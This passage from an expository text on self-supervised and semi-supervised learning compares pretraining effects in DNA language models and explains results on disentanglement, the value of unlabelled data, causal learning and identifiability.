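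*DNA Language Models* (Karpinsky, Mozziconacci and Delcey, 2026) measured the effect of pretraining on three networks. DNABERT-2 is a transformer with 117 million parameters. The other two are convolutional networks, U-Net and ConvNova, and ConvNova has at most 27 million parameters. Pretraining used 32.5 billion letters of DNA from 135 species, with some letters or groups of letters hidden. The table shows each network's score after fine-tuning, with and without this pretraining, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

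| Task | DNABERT-2: pretrained | DNABERT-2: from scratch | U-Net: pretrained | U-Net: from scratch | ConvNova: pretrained | ConvNova: from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where cells cut and join RNA | 85.0 | 55.5 | 86.2 | 84.8 | 84.6 | 86.4 |
| Where copying of a gene starts | 77.4 | 54.3 | 81.7 | 81.2 | 74.3 | 74.1 |
| Where control proteins bind, human | 70.1 | 32.9 | 42.1 | 43.9 | 44.4 | 47.2 |
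| Where control proteins bind, mouse | 68.4 | 50.2 | 59.0 | 56.2 | 67.7 | 66.3 |
| Chemical marks, yeast | 56.0 | 42.3 | 47.1 | 47.1 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| Coronavirus variants | 71.0 | 67.9 | 66.0 | 65.0 | 68.7 | 67.9 |
| Average of 28 datasets | 66.9 | 46.0 | 57.8 | 57.5 | 61.1 | 61.3 |

With pretraining, DNABERT-2 did better than both convolutional networks. Without it, DNABERT-2 lost 21 points and fell far behind them, while their scores hardly changed. About three quarters of the pretrained DNABERT-2's lead over an unpretrained ConvNova came from the five human datasets on control proteins, and on two of the other tasks one of the convolutional networks did better without pretraining. The datasets had between a few thousand and more than 70,000 labelled sequences, so pretraining might still help the convolutional networks when only a hundred labelled sequences are available.

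### Architecture as a substitute for pretraining

Karpinsky and colleagues attribute the difference to what each network can do before training. Many control signals in DNA are short patterns, called *motifs*, that can occur at different positions. A convolutional filter slides a short window along the sequence, so once it learns a motif in one place, it can detect that motif anywhere. A transformer can combine letters from anywhere in the sequence, so it has to learn from data which combinations matter. With enough labels it could learn this during fine-tuning, but pretraining supplies far more examples.

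On this reading, pretraining makes up for a weak inductive bias, and a developer who already knows what kind of pattern to look for can build that knowledge into the network instead. The earlier experiments with long inputs fit this reading, since pretraining on the task's own data let ordinary transformers match a more specialised design.

How a model splits DNA into chunks may matter as much as its architecture. DNABERT-2 uses a vocabulary of 4,096 chunks of varying length, built by repeatedly merging the most common neighbouring pairs. The motif TATAAA might be split into TATA and AA in one sequence but across GTA and TAAA in another, so the network has to learn that different combinations of chunks can contain the same motif.

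When Karpinsky and colleagues gave the convolutional networks DNA in the same kind of chunks that DNABERT-2 reads, U-Net's average fell from 57.8 to 34.5 and ConvNova's from 61.1 to 49.7, even with pretraining. ConvNova's new score was not far above the 46.0 that DNABERT-2 scored without pretraining. Much of DNABERT-2's gain from pretraining may therefore have come from overcoming the awkwardness of reading DNA in these chunks.

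*Tokenization to Transfer* (2026) supports this with seven DNA models and 52 tasks. Models with random weights were surprisingly strong, and those that read single letters often matched or beat larger pretrained models that read chunks. Models that read chunks seemed to benefit more from pretraining. The pretrained models were also poor at recognising mutations known to matter in medicine. Satter and colleagues likewise found that skipping pretraining hurt DNABERT-2 and another transformer much more than it hurt HyenaDNA. But HyenaDNA both reads single letters and uses long convolutions, so either could explain the difference. A better test would be to train one transformer on single letters and another on chunks, each with and without pretraining.

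A model may also need only a small part of its pretraining. Satter and colleagues removed sequences from the training set once the model could predict them well. In the most extreme case, this cut computing time to 4 per cent of the original with little drop in performance on later tasks.

### Pretraining on a small set of relevant DNA

Convolutional networks can benefit from pretraining too. Mupparapu and colleagues pretrained a 30-layer network on just 4,780 sequences from a gene-finding task, hiding 15 per cent of the letters and ignoring the labels. They then fine-tuned it on that task and three others.

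Scores for gene finding, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.38 to 0.50. Scores for predicting methylation, a chemical change to DNA, rose from 0.89 to 0.94, where guessing scores 0.5. The other two tasks hardly changed. On methylation, the pretrained network with a quarter of the labels beat the same network trained from scratch on all of them, so the saving *U* was more than 3. With a tenth of the labels, it scored slightly below the network trained from scratch.

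So a suitable architecture does not always make pretraining unnecessary. Gene finding may need more than short motifs, because its sequences are up to 14,000 letters long and the network has to label every letter as part of a gene or not. That does not explain the gain on methylation, where the inputs were only 512 letters long.

Adding knowledge about genes helped at least as much as pretraining. The parts of a gene come in a certain order, so Mupparapu and colleagues added a layer that scores how plausibly one label follows another. This raised the gene-finding score from 0.50 to 0.64. The best model pretrained on whole genomes reached 0.68, and Augustus, a program built around the structure of genes, reached 0.80. The gain from pretraining also looks smaller against a stronger baseline, an earlier network of similar design that scored 0.46 from labels alone.

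### Why protein sequences offer more to learn

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Protein language models learn by predicting amino acids in known sequences, and they have helped greatly in predicting that shape. Souza and Mehta give two reasons why models of cells have not matched this success. First, protein sequences are exact, while RNA counts are full of errors. Second, a protein's sequence contains almost all the information that determines its shape, a rule known as *Anfinsen's principle*, whereas a cell's state also depends on signals from its surroundings and on changes to proteins after the cell has made them.

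The pretext task can therefore teach a model about a protein's shape, because knowing which parts of the chain touch improves its predictions. Suppose two amino acids far apart in the chain touch in the folded protein, and one must have a positive charge and the other a negative one. If a mutation reverses one charge, the protein usually survives only if the other reverses too. Suppose also that the first amino acid is positive in half of the related proteins and negative in the other half. A model that ignores the second amino acid can only guess the charge of the first, with a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. A model that has learned how the two charges are linked can reduce the loss to zero.

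Even a model given the cell's exact state could not predict whether the RNA count for the gene in the earlier example would be zero, so some of its error would remain no matter how much biology it learned.

A DNA sequence is exact, but much of it is hard to predict from its surroundings. *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics* compares models trained on text with models trained on DNA. The DNA models gave nearly equal probabilities to the possible continuations, and models that differed only in their random starting weights made different predictions. The function of DNA also depends on the cell. One task used by Mupparapu and colleagues is to predict whether a stretch of DNA is accessible in each of 125 cell types. The same sequence can be accessible in one type and not in another, so a model trained only on sequences needs labels to learn the difference.

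Protein language models that capture a protein's shape may not capture everything else it does. The comparison across species gives some indirect evidence on this. TranscriptFormer and two competing models represent genes by the output of protein language models, which should help them match related genes in different animals. All three scored below Geneformer and scTOP, which each used a catalogue of corresponding genes. The models differ in many other ways, so this does not measure the value of the protein representations. To measure it, researchers would have to change only the gene representations and keep the rest of the cell model fixed.

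## Twelve thousand models: what unlabelled data cannot determine

Pretraining on EEG missed the timing that some tasks depend on, and pretraining on cell atlases missed the effects of changing a gene. A better pretext task might fix either problem, but unlabelled data alone cannot show which features a later task will need. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, trained more than 12,000 models to pick out simple properties of pictures, such as an object's shape and colour, without labels. The results depended heavily on chance, and there was no reliable way to find the good models without labels. They also proved that the task is impossible without further assumptions.

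### Separating the factors behind a picture

A *factor of variation* is a property that differs from picture to picture, such as the size of an object. A representation is *disentangled* if each factor has its own number, so that changing only the size changes only one number. Researchers hoped that classifiers trained on disentangled representations would need fewer labels, since a classifier for size could ignore the other numbers.

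All six methods in the study were versions of the *variational autoencoder*. Its encoder turns a picture into ten bell curves, the program samples one number from each, and a decoder reconstructs the picture from the ten numbers. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises bell curves that differ from a standard one. Each method changes the penalty differently, mostly to make the ten numbers vary independently.

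The pictures came from seven collections with known factors, including simple shapes, cars and toys. Locatello and colleagues trained every method on every collection with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, producing 12,600 models. (The seed sets the random numbers used in training, including the starting weights.) They then used the known factors to score each model on six measures of disentanglement.

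On average, the choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variation in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent. The rest was due to the random seed, so a model with poor settings could outscore one with better settings if it had a luckier seed.

### Choosing a model without labels

A developer with no labels would have to pick a model some other way. Locatello and colleagues tested quantities already computed during training, such as the redrawing error, but found no clear link between them and disentanglement.

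They also tried reusing settings that had worked elsewhere. They picked the best-scoring settings for one seed, trained with another seed, and checked how often the result was at least as good as a randomly chosen model:

| | Same pictures | Different pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Same measure | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different measure | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Settings chosen on one collection of pictures were therefore only a little better than random settings when used on another. Even this small improvement required labels, because scoring models on the first collection requires knowing its factors. LeJEPA's training loss looked like a better guide, but LeJEPA's developers had used labels to calibrate the loss.

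Disentanglement did not reliably reduce the need for labels either. To measure this, Locatello and colleagues divided a classifier's accuracy with 100 labelled pictures by its accuracy with 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not consistently have higher ratios. Since few of the models separated the factors well, the result doesn't show that a properly disentangled representation would be useless. A 2020 follow-up by Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, lists later work that found such representations useful for fairness and abstract visual reasoning.

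### Two sets of factors, one set of pictures

More pictures would not have solved the problem. Suppose a program draws discs with two independent factors, size *s* and brightness *b*. Each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new factors:

*u* = (*s* + *b*)/√2 and *v* = (*s* − *b*)/√2.

*u* and *v* each have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Because *s* and *b* are independent and normal, *u* and *v* are independent too. A second program could pick *u* and *v* at random, compute *s* = (*u* + *v*)/√2 and *b* = (*u* − *v*)/√2, and then draw the disc. The two programs produce the same distribution of pictures, so it is impossible to tell from the discs alone, however many there are, which pair of factors is the real one.

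This matters if the encoder can keep only one number. Suppose it keeps *u*, and the task is to tell large discs from small ones by predicting whether *s* is positive. The best guess is that *s* has the same sign as *u*. If we plot the discs with *s* and *b* as coordinates, the lines *s* = 0 and *u* = 0 cross at 45 degrees. The signs differ in two opposite wedges of 45 degrees each, which together make up a quarter of the circle. The discs are spread evenly in all directions, so the guess is right 75 per cent of the time, however many labels the classifier gets. If the encoder had kept *s*, one labelled disc would have been enough to classify every disc correctly.

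If an encoder keeps both *u* and *v*, a linear probe can recover the size by adding them, although learning the extra weight may take more labels.

The theorem extends this to two or more independent factors with continuous distributions. There are always infinitely many ways to mix them so that every new factor depends on every old one, without changing the overall distribution. For example, if size and brightness are spread evenly between 0 and 1, we can stretch each into a bell curve, rotate the pair and squeeze the results back between 0 and 1. The new factors are again independent and evenly spread, and a disc with size 0.84 and brightness 0.50 gets 0.76 on both.

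Locatello and colleagues note that a method can still succeed in practice if its inductive bias favours the factors that produced the pictures. But then the bias determines which set of factors the method finds, since the pictures fit both sets equally well.

### The same inputs can have any labels

The same problem applies to predicting labels. If four of ten photographs have yes-or-no labels, the other six can be labelled in 64 ways. Each of the six is a yes in half of these labellings and a no in the other half, so every method gets an average of three right across all 64, whatever it learned in pretraining. This is a small case of the *no free lunch* theorem, which Hernandez-Garcia connects with the result on disentanglement. He adds that both have limited impact on applications because practical methods use many inductive biases.

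Shi and colleagues show that a contrastive encoder can fail even when the label is a simple property of the picture. Suppose the pictures show circles and squares, each red or blue, and the augmentations change neither shape nor colour. The best encoder that outputs two numbers places the four kinds of picture at the four compass points, but the loss doesn't determine which kind goes where. If the circles end up north and south and the squares east and west, no straight line separates them, so a linear probe can't recover the shape even though the representation contains it.

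Unlabelled data can therefore reduce the number of labels needed only if something limits which labellings are possible or likely. Theorists usually start by assuming that the correct labelling rule belongs to a known *class*.

### What Ben-David, Lu and Pál proved

Unlabelled data may do little to reduce the number of labels needed, even for a very simple hypothesis class. In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) compared an ordinary supervised learner with one that also knows the exact distribution of the inputs, knowledge at least as useful as unlimited unlabelled data.

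Their simplest class consists of thresholds. Suppose a patient is healthy if a blood value is at or below some unknown limit. A supervised learner can place the limit at the highest value that belongs to a labelled healthy patient. To get an error below ε with probability 1 − δ, this takes at most

ln(1/δ)/ε labels.

A learner that knows the distribution can do better by placing the limit between the highest healthy value and the lowest unhealthy one, with half of the patients in the gap on each side. This takes at most

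(ln(1/δ) + ln 2)/(2ε) labels.

For an error of 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the formulas give about 300 labels for the supervised learner and 185 for the learner that knows the distribution. Ben-David and colleagues also prove that no other use of the distribution can do much better. As the required confidence rises, the supervised learner needs at most about twice as many labels as the other learner, so Newell and Deng's saving *U* is at most about 1.

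This holds even if the blood values form two obvious clusters. We can stretch some parts of the scale and compress others until the patients are evenly spread, and any threshold on the old scale is still a threshold on the new one. So the clusters don't help unless we also assume that the threshold lies between them.

For inputs that are a single number with a smooth distribution, Ben-David and colleagues proved that the saving in labels is at most a constant factor for thresholds, with or without noisy labels, and for rules made of several intervals when the labels are noisy. They conjectured that every class of rules has such a constant, and that it holds for all distributions of the inputs.

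### When clusters mislead

The usual extra assumption is that the boundary between classes runs through a region with few examples. Ben-David and colleagues give cases where this is wrong even though each class forms a single cluster. If two equally common classes follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and averages of 0 and 2, their sum has a single peak at 1, and the best boundary is at that peak, where examples are most common.

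In another case the second bell curve is wider and further away, so the sum does have a dip. A boundary at the dip makes about a quarter more errors than the best boundary, and with less regular curves it can make twice as many. A supervised learner that ignored the unlabelled data would approach the best boundary as it got more labels. Ben-David and colleagues also object that there is no reliable way to check whether such assumptions hold.

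### Where unlabelled data save more

Later work supports part of the conjecture and refutes the rest. Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013) proved in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* that, if the supervised learner is allowed twice the error, the saving is limited for any finite class that includes the rules "always yes" and "always no". The limit grows with the logarithm of the number of rules in the class. They proved a somewhat weaker limit for infinite classes that can produce every possible labelling only on small sets of inputs.

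But no single limit holds for all classes. Suppose emails are described by which of 100,000 words they contain, and the label depends on whether one unknown word is present. That word occurs in half of all emails and every other word in 1 per cent, independently. With four labelled emails, two with each label, each wrong word matches all the labels with probability 0.01² × 0.99², or about 0.0001. About ten wrong words therefore match by chance, and the labelled emails don't show which word is right.

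A large set of unlabelled emails makes the common word easy to identify. The labels only need to show whether the answer is this word or one of the rare ones. Confusing two rare words would change the label of at most 2 per cent of emails, so the learner can treat all the rare words as one rule. The unlabelled emails help without any assumption that the classes form clusters, because they show which rules give nearly the same answers.

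*The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning* (Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi, 2019) calculates how much knowing the distribution reduces the number of labels needed for this kind of problem. That number grows with the logarithm of the number of words if the distribution is unknown, but doesn't grow if it is known. The paper also proves that knowing the distribution doesn't reduce the number of labels needed if the class contains every possible labelling.

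Clusters can also greatly reduce the number of labels needed when the assumption about them holds. *Unlabeled data* (2008) shows that for large classes of problems, using unlabelled data significantly improves on supervised learning. The benefit depends on whether the unlabelled examples reveal gaps that the labelled ones are too sparse to show. In two dimensions, 100 points scattered over a unit square are typically about 0.1 apart, while 10,000 points are about 0.01 apart. A gap of 0.05 between two clusters is therefore visible in the larger set but not in the smaller one.

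Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019) argue in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* that many such demonstrations rely on overly generous assumptions. Some give the learner the exact distribution, and others change the set of problems as the number of examples grows, for example by choosing gaps that only the unlabelled data can reveal. They prove that unlabelled data cannot make an unlearnable problem learnable if the amount of it is a fixed function of the number of labels.

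They did find fixed sets of problems where unlabelled data speed up learning. In one, the error with *n* labels is proportional to 1/*n* instead of 1/√*n*, so cutting it to a tenth takes ten times as many labels instead of a hundred times as many.

### A saving that may be hard to compute

In *Relatively Smart II*, Dughmi and Pour (2026) ask how many labels a learner needs to match the best method designed for a particular distribution of inputs. They count only accuracy that can be certified from unlabelled data. They give a method no credit for working well on one distribution if the data could equally have come from another on which it fails.

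Suppose the specialised method needs *m* labels. A learner with no unlabelled data can come within a constant factor of the method's certified error by choosing any rule in the class that fits the labelled examples, but it may need on the order of *m*² labels. Adding on the order of *m*² unlabelled examples reduces the number of labels needed to *m*. If *m* is 100, that could mean thousands fewer labels.

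However, the learner that achieves this is impractical because it has to compute the best possible method for each new set of inputs. Dughmi and Pour prove that no efficient general-purpose learner can avoid the extra labels if it can access the class only by repeatedly querying for the rule that best fits a set of labelled examples. This holds even if the learner is given the exact distribution. The proof doesn't cover learners that exploit the structure of a particular class, so efficient methods may still exist for specific problems.

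### Whether the input causes the label

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) offers a way to predict when unlabelled data will help. Unlabelled data show only how common each input is, but to predict labels, a model needs the probability of each label given the input. The paper proposes that the frequency of inputs gives no information about that probability when the input causes the label, but often gives some when the label causes the input.

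In their example of an input that causes its label, the input is an RNA sequence and the label is the protein it encodes. A cell reads the RNA three letters at a time and adds one amino acid to the protein for each triplet. A collection of RNA sequences shows which triplets are common, but not which amino acid each one stands for. If the cell used a different code, the same sequences could still be common. This argument assumes that whatever makes some causes common is unrelated to how causes produce their effects, an assumption often called *independent mechanisms*.

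Handwritten digits are an example of the opposite direction, because the writer's intention to write a 1 or a 7 causes the shape on the page. The shapes are therefore a mixture of 1s and 7s. They may form two clusters, in which case a few labels are enough to identify which digit each cluster represents.

The causal direction is a useful guide to whether unlabelled data will help, but it isn't enough to tell. In an audiobook, the written words cause the sounds, yet a model can't learn spelling from audio alone. In the EEG experiments, the instruction to imagine a movement caused the brain activity, but pretraining still helped little.

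The assumption can also fail in the other direction. A protein's sequence causes its shape, but pretraining on sequences has greatly helped predict shapes. Natural selection probably explains this, because proteins that don't fold properly tend to disappear. How common a sequence is therefore depends on how sequences produce shapes.

### What pairs of views can identify

The theorem of Locatello and colleagues assumes that the pictures come one at a time, with no information about how they are related. Pairs of views provide that information. If an augmentation keeps a disc's size but redraws its brightness at random, size is more stable across each pair than any mixture of size and brightness. A learner can therefore use the pairs to single out size, which it could not do with separate pictures.

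Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) prove a general version in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They call the factors that stay the same in both views *content* and the others *style*. View matching can recover the content even if the factors influence one another. This is an advantage over the spectral account, which focuses on ranking features by stability. The proof assumes that each picture determines its factors, that the augmentation never alters the content, and that every style factor changes in at least some pairs.

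But it can't separate the factors within the content. If size and position both stay the same, so does any mixture of them, so the original ambiguity remains. Someone also has to decide what counts as style, as with any choice of augmentations.

### Time and a second recording

Other replies come from work on *nonlinear independent component analysis*, the problem of recovering independent sources from an unknown mixture. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that this is generally impossible when the examples are independent draws from one distribution. In *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (2016), Hyvärinen and Morioka showed that changes over time can make recovery possible. Their method cuts a recording into segments and trains a network to recognise which segment each moment came from.

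Suppose *s* has a variance of 4 and *b* a variance of 1 in the first segment, and the variances swap in the second. In the first segment, *u* and *v* have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 and variances of 2.5 each, so their correlation is 0.6. In the second it is −0.6. The correlation between *s* and *b* is zero in both, so *u* and *v* can't be the independent sources.

This requires the sources to be independent within each segment and to change in sufficiently different ways between segments. If both variances doubled, *u* and *v* would remain uncorrelated and the ambiguity would return. The mixture must also preserve all the information about the sources.

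A second recording of the same independent sources, such as measurements from another instrument, can also help. Each recording can mix the sources in its own unknown way. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (Gresele, Rubenstein and colleagues, 2019) shows that the sources are still recoverable if noise affects each source separately and the two recordings are different enough. Photographs and their captions fit these assumptions less well, because a caption omits much of what the photograph shows.
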